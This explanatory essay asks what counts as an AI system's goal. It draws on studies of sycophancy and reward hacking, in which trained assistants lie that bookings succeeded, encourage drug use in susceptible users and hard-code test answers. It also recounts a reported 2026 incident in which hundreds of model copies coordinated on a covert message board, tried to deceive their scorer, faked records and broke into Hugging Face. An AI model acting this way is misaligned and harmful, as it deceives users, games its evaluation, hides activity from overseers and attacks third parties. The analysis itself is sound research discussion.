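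The company counted hearts because, of the several kinds of reaction Han and colleagues compared, hearts had the strongest link with whether new users were still active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with an 8 per cent rise in the odds of staying. This does not show that winning more hearts makes people stay, since people who already like the assistant may both leave hearts and come back. An affectionate goodbye might also add hearts without bringing anybody back.

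So the company's target, the reward's target and the model's behaviour can differ, as the householder's wishes and the thermostat's setting did. If hearts stopped predicting who stayed, Meta's researchers would have a reason to choose another signal, and training on it would produce a different model. Until then, the finished model would keep sending love. By the causal definition of an agent, the model together with its training is therefore a better candidate than the finished model alone for the agent that pursues hearts. The reward is better described as that agent's target, since a formula has no effect until a training process uses it.

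OpenAI's case is less clear. Under its published guidelines, its models were not supposed to be sycophantic, and the company acted against the flattery once it noticed the problem. Both facts count against the idea that flattery was its goal. But it released the update because users liked it, and withdrew it after two days of watching usage and feedback. Users were complaining at the time that the model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. One remedy the company announced was to give more weight to *long-term* user satisfaction. Perhaps it was seeking approval all along and had measured it over too short a time.

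### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of this problem in the laboratory, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with small open models that had been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. After each round of conversations, they retrained the assistant to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

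In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, which the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned an error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to a drug, and rated the assistant well for supporting them, and within a few rounds it was encouraging them.

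Realistically, not everybody would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made most of the users sensible and only 2 per cent susceptible. The susceptible users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the assistant. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the others appropriate advice. When the researchers kept a user's story almost the same but changed his character, the same model gave him the opposite advice.

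To see why training would produce this, suppose that susceptible users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, and everybody else does the reverse. Giving everybody sound advice earns an average of 0.96, and giving everybody encouragement earns −0.96. Giving each group the response it prefers earns 1. That is only 0.04 more than sound advice for everybody, but training would still favor it because no user rates it lower.

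The behaviour of a model like this is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, someone who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible user. A standard test that lacks the cues that trigger the behaviour could miss it every time. The models trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

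The remedies did not work well either. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from learning to lie, but the assistant instead learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

These results come from simulated users whose ratings the researchers designed, so they show what behavior training can produce when users give such ratings, but not how often real people do. The Meta experiment used real users, but the worst model behavior reported was excessive affection.

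### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on *preference training*, the stage at which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. This explanation is plausible because people often prefer to be agreed with. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training.

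Three kinds of test measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it agrees with the user's opinions, and whether it flatters people who ask for personal advice. After the models had learned from examples of good replies, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases, 11.7 points on the test of opinions, came at a later stage that did not involve anyone's approval and rewarded answers a program can check.

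This is good evidence that a model can be sycophantic before anyone trains it on preferences, but it does not rule out approval as a cause. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models wrote many of the examples, and those models had been through preference training. The model may have copied the habit from models that acquired it by pleasing people. Other evidence on the early stages also conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that an early finding of sycophancy in models before any such training did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

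*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Its theorems state that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are more common among high-reward replies than among the model's replies overall. Suppose that a model agrees with a mistaken user in 40 per cent of its replies. Training will raise that rate if 60 per cent of its best-rated replies agree with the user, and lower it if only 30 per cent do. The same method can therefore have opposite effects, depending on who gives the ratings and what the model already tends to write.

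Companies can also produce sycophancy while aiming at something else. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warm gave more wrong answers, and that the increase was larger when the user had stated a belief. An assistant may therefore agree too much because it was trained to sound friendly, even if nothing in the loop rated agreement.

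### Changes without any training

The fast loop works without changing the model's weights. In Pan, He and colleagues (2024), *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, one copy of a language model rewrote a college application essay five times, while another copy, the judge, commented on each version and scored it out of ten. Both copies used the same written criteria. Human readers, who saw each essay separately, also scored them by those criteria.

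With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human readers' scores. By the last rewrite, the readers thought the essays were getting worse, while the judge's scores stayed high. The gap was clear when author and judge were given the same number of earlier drafts and comments, but not statistically significant when one was given more than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model with the same history come to make the same mistakes. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human readers liked its later essays better.

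The experiment also shows why testing single replies would miss the problem. The researchers gave each essay to another copy of the judge that had not seen the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The judge would therefore have passed a test on one essay at a time. The model's output depends on its weights, the current request and the conversation so far, and a test on a single reply includes no earlier conversation.

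Small changes can also add up. If each rewrite made a text 10 per cent more hostile, one rewrite would hardly be noticeable, but ten would make it about 2.6 times as hostile. Pan and colleagues, a different group, describe a loop of this kind in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. In the essay experiment, the judge's score stopped matching the quality it was supposed to measure. Here, engagement increased as intended, but the tweets also became more toxic, which nobody was scoring. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this as a general risk for agents that process their own previous outputs.

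Later work has found fast loops in stronger models. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write programs and revise each one after seeing a test it had failed. In 184 problems, the researchers had swapped the expected answers of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. Every model they tried did worse after revising than at first, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading commercial models of 2025. GPT-5 tended to break its program to satisfy a wrong test and fix it when shown a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, though it improved from turn to turn when all the tests were correct.

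It is debatable whether this is reward hacking. Most of the models' errors looked like those of a programmer who trusts the tests and so may reasonably conclude that she has misunderstood the problem. But some programs listed the wrong answer as a special case, which makes a test pass without a new understanding of the problem. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to write better code over several turns, these special cases rose from 73 to 435, and all errors of this general kind rose from 229 to 855. The slow loop had made the model more responsive to the fast one. Adding misleading tests to the training reduced the total to 85.

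Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a fast loop made of users' ratings. They gave assistants a record of what the assistant had done in past cases and how users had reacted, followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose what had earned good ratings before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant with a record of praise for soothing replies told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. No model behaved this way without the record.

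The researchers wrote those records by hand, so the 60 per cent is not an estimate of how often assistants would get into this state by themselves. One model did get into it by itself, in a separate run of 100 rounds with simulated customers. It behaved well until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Greater ability did not reliably protect a model, as the essay experiment had suggested it might. GPT-5 did best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also very capable, did worst.

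### Seeking approval, or shaped by it

Suppose an assistant praises a bad business plan. It may have a habit of praising plans that survived training because praise earned good ratings. Or it may work out what this user will approve of and write that. On Wright's account of goals, even the habit exists for the sake of approval, because approval explains why it is there. To tell whether the assistant is following a habit or seeking this user's approval, we have to change what earns approval while keeping the weights fixed, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

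Shao and colleagues carried out part of such a test by removing the record. This showed that the record caused the bad choices, but the models might only have been copying their past actions. A better experiment would keep those actions in the record and swap their ratings. A model that follows approval would then change its choices, while one that copies would not. There is some reason to expect a mixture of the two. When the researchers told the models to treat the record as a reference and decide for themselves, the rate of bad choices fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent, which suggests that the models made some of the bad choices because they relied too much on precedent.

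The experiment must also separate approval from helpfulness. If a user says she likes blunt criticism and the assistant becomes blunt, it may only be doing what she asked. The case of the shot patient is more revealing because what had earned praise clearly differed from what he needed.

The model that Williams and colleagues trained to target gullible users looks more like it is seeking approval, since it changed its advice depending on the user. But it would behave the same way if it had only learned two habits, encouraging users who sound gullible and advising everyone else properly. An experimenter could test this with a user who sounds gullible but says he will give good ratings only to replies that help him stay off drugs. If the model still encourages him to use drugs, it is following the old cue even though doing so loses his approval.

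Asking the model for its reasons is less useful. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being and seldom mentioned anything like ratings. This is consistent with a learned habit accompanied by an excuse, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply.

The difference affects how well a repair would work, because training can remove a habit, but a model that seeks approval might find another way to get it as soon as the first stopped working. The booking assistant trained with the filter may have had only a habit of discouraging trips. It learned to talk people out of their trips instead of lying to them, but the filter acted only during training, so the workaround came from the training process rather than from the finished assistant.

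## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: one model, many agents

In July 2026, hundreds of copies of OpenAI's models worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face first blamed "an autonomous AI agent". According to later reports, about 700 agents took part, nearly all of them copies of one model. It is easier to tell how many agents are in the loop with a chat assistant, which usually deals with one user at a time.

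### What happened

The copies were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task specifies a weakness in a piece of software, which the model must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of attempts that were supposed to be isolated from each other.

Some of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI stated in its August 2026 technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the copies discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

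The fullest account of the copies' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 attempts had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those attempts had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

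Within hours of starting the board, the copies had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so they could have passed just by submitting the flag.

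### What a harness adds

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The *harness* is the software that lets the model act. The harness sends the model its instructions and the task. When the model writes a command, the harness carries it out on a computer, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. We can call this sequence a *run*. The two reports call each run an agent, but that assumes we already know which thing is the agent.

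The message board connected the runs' loops. One run posted a message, and another run's harness fetched it and added it to the text the model was reading. The message changed what the second run wrote, and the second run's reply could change what the first run did next. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, as in the fast loop of a chat assistant.

The scorer was also part of this loop, although it scored each run only after the run had ended. How the agents expected to be scored affected what they tried. Some also arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had submitted their answers, too late to help their own runs but in time for later runs to use. In training, scores also change the weights, which creates a slower feedback loop.

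### Five candidates

The smallest thing that could have had the goal is the single run. Each run had its own task and budget, and runs with the same weights made different choices. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third run objected. A run that had planned a risky experiment to benefit the others called it off minutes before submitting, because it estimated the risk to its own result at over 10 per cent. We would expect this if each run wanted to pass its own task.

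But a run is hard to treat as a single unit. If its computer was reset to an earlier state, the run lost its memory of recent work, while its messages stayed on the board. METR found one run that came across its own messages and did not remember sending them. The run that started the main board also handed its notes to a newer run with the same task and a larger budget, then stepped back while the newer run continued the project.

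The trained model is a larger candidate for the part that has the goal. Its weights help explain why the runs were so alike. Two runs started message boards about five hours apart, and the second did not know about the first. Two others seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Runs often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because the runs were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

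"The Pando Problem" (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, uses an aspen grove in Utah to discuss what counts as one AI. The grove, called Pando, looks like a forest, but its tens of thousands of trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system. Kulveit warns against assuming that AI systems come in units like people, each with one body and one memory. An AI's "self" might be a single conversation, the character the model plays, or the weights.

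The comparison with Pando fails in one respect, because fixed weights cannot carry information between runs as connected roots can carry water between trunks. Without a channel such as the board, one run's discovery would have been useless to the rest. Shared weights can explain why many runs had the same kind of goal, but they do not make those runs a single agent.

Some evidence supports counting the model and its harness together. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products instead of the simpler instructions used in research. So a test of the weights in one harness may not reliably predict their behavior in another. The result is preliminary, though. OpenAI did not name the model, and it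 changed the harness and the instructions together. The new instructions may also have ruled out some ways of trying to pass the test without changing the goal of passing it.

The case for treating the group as the agent draws on systems theory, the study of how wholes arise from interacting parts. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* argues that a system of fairly simple agents can have collective agency, and that researchers who study models one at a time will underestimate what such systems can do. It says that to have agency, a system must act toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails the last two conditions.

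The group of runs seems to meet all three. Its shared files held findings about the scorer that no run had gathered alone. When one run confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, the share of runs on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. The group also divided its work. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from one coordinator.

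Still, a group can do things its members can't do alone without having a goal that none of them has. Passengers can move a stalled bus by pushing it together, even if each only wants to get to work. To find a goal that belongs to the group, we need cases where that goal conflicts with the members' goals.

Some runs volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, and one wrote, "We should obey collective." But many volunteers had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or expected the scorer to fail them anyway. Suppose a volunteer has a 1 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other runs by one percentage point each. The volunteer gives up 0.01 expected passes, and the others gain 3. A run that cared only about its own result would still refuse, but a very slight concern for the others would make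 it agree. A volunteer that expected to pass would be much better evidence of a group goal. The run that called off its experiment was more than 90 per cent confident in the method it had used to find its flag.

The group was also poorly coordinated at times. Runs disrupted each other's work, and one run allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead. But people in companies do such things too, so this is only weak evidence that the group had no goal.

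The largest candidate is the training process together with the developer. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other copies. Its staff reviewed the training and found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for going out of bounds. In one task, the model was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it gained access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded. In one training run that contributed to the model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system became more common as training went on.

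On Wright's account of goals, this history helps explain what the probing was for, since runs probed partly because probing had earned rewards. But nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, because the terms of METR's investigation excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

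### Answers, or the scorer?

In August, METR concluded that the models' main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked. By contrast, Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes the models as looking for solutions.

This conclusion rests largely on what the runs wrote as they worked. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of 100 runs that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and label every motive each run expressed.

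| Motive expressed | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another run | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other runs | 21 |

At least 86 runs must have expressed both of the top two motives, so these counts barely distinguish them. METR therefore relied on a second set of labels, in which GPT-5.6 Sol assigned each run one main motive. The main motive was to understand the scorer in about 60 runs and to find solutions or records in about 30. The two motives still overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might show how the scorer had treated it.

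The labels are also open to doubt. METR's staff had no time to check them carefully. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the run it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that the runs had faked, although all the fakes METR found were small tests.

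Even accurate labels would describe only what the runs wrote, which may not have caused their behaviour. But the runs' actions support the labels. The runs already had a way to produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. They also worked hard to alter their records, which makes sense only if they expected something to read those records.

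The reasoning is therefore fairly good evidence of what the runs were looking for, but weaker evidence of why. One run called its help to the others altruistic, but that does not show that altruism was the cause. A comment on a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, written by one of the investigators, suggests a simpler explanation. The system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. On this view, helping other runs was a way to pass, much as moving to the right-hand square was a way for the mouse to get the cheese.

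### Four comparisons that would help

Experiments could help choose between the candidates. METR could not run any on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and says it also withdrew its own researchers' access. Four comparisons would be especially useful, but neither report includes any of them in full.

An experimenter could remove the board. OpenAI did something close to this on 6 July, when it replaced the service that carried an earlier board, which erased the messages. It restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July the runs had a new board. The runs therefore didn't need the old messages to begin again, but they could still communicate, so a proper test would give the same model the same tasks with no channel between runs. If single runs still tried to break into outside systems for clues about the scorer, that would be good evidence that each run had the goal itself.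 If they gave up, or just submitted their flags, the group must have contributed something, though it might have been only information or encouragement.

Changing the scorer would help to separate a run's goal from the group's. Suppose the experimenter truthfully told half of the runs that the scorer checked only the flag. A run that wanted only to pass should then submit the flag and stop. A run that stayed to help the others would seem to have a wider goal. The experimenter could also change the scorer without telling the runs. They would have no reason to behave differently, because each would be scored only after it ended, but a model trained on the new scores might.

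The third comparison would change the model but keep the board, the harness and the tasks the same. If very different models also formed groups and attacked outsiders, the situation would explain more of the behaviour than any one set of weights. The incident provides a little evidence, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined in. But they made up only about 5 per cent of the attackers, and neither report states how many runs OpenAI launched with each model. A run of the research model was about 19 times as likely to join as a run of Sol if OpenAI launched equal numbers of each, but only equally likely if 95 per cent of the runs used the research model. METR also mentions improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so OpenAI's models are probably not the only ones that set them up.

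Finally, an experimenter could run one agent alone with a much larger budget. This would help separate the effect of other agents from the effect of time, because OpenAI found that runs with more time were more likely to join the board. If a lone run attacked an outside company, the goal would not require the group. If it tried and failed, the group might have supplied only the ability. METR's staff thought that even a very long run could not have achieved some of the group's results alone, but they had not tested this. On 8 May, four days before the first known post on any of the boards, a run during training could not reach online documents it needed and tried to get around the block on internet access. The attempt failed, but it shows that a run can try to bypass restrictions without encouragement from others.

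Until somebody makes these comparisons, the most plausible account is that each run was trying to pass, as it understood the task, and that training had made most runs willing to break rules to pass. The board then let them work together. It is less certain that the group also had a goal of its own, because most of what it did would have helped its members pass if their beliefs about the scorer had been true.

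### What to test, and whom to hold responsible

An evaluator who tests each run separately could easily miss behaviour like this. Suppose one run in a thousand would start a message board. Someone who tests 100 runs separately has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If a company launches 10,000 runs together, about ten will try to start a board, and other runs may find one and join it, even if they would never have started one themselves. Testing the group therefore means launching many runs at once, with the same harness and budgets they will have in deployment.

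The choice of unit also affects the remedy. Early on 12 July, many of the runs stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack began to wind down. Stopping runs does not change the model's weights, so new copies could do the same again. OpenAI later shut down the research model and locked away its weights, which treats the model as the source of the danger. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol publicly available with extra safeguards, which treats the model and its surrounding software as the thing to make safe. Neither remedy addresses the material that runs leave behind. On 19 July, runs of a different internal model found material from the earlier activity and used it in an attack on OpenAI's own systems.

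Only the last of the five candidates includes anybody who could pay compensation or answer to a court. OpenAI could be responsible without having meant any harm, just as a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite she never wanted, especially if she had been warned about the dog. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose runs were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
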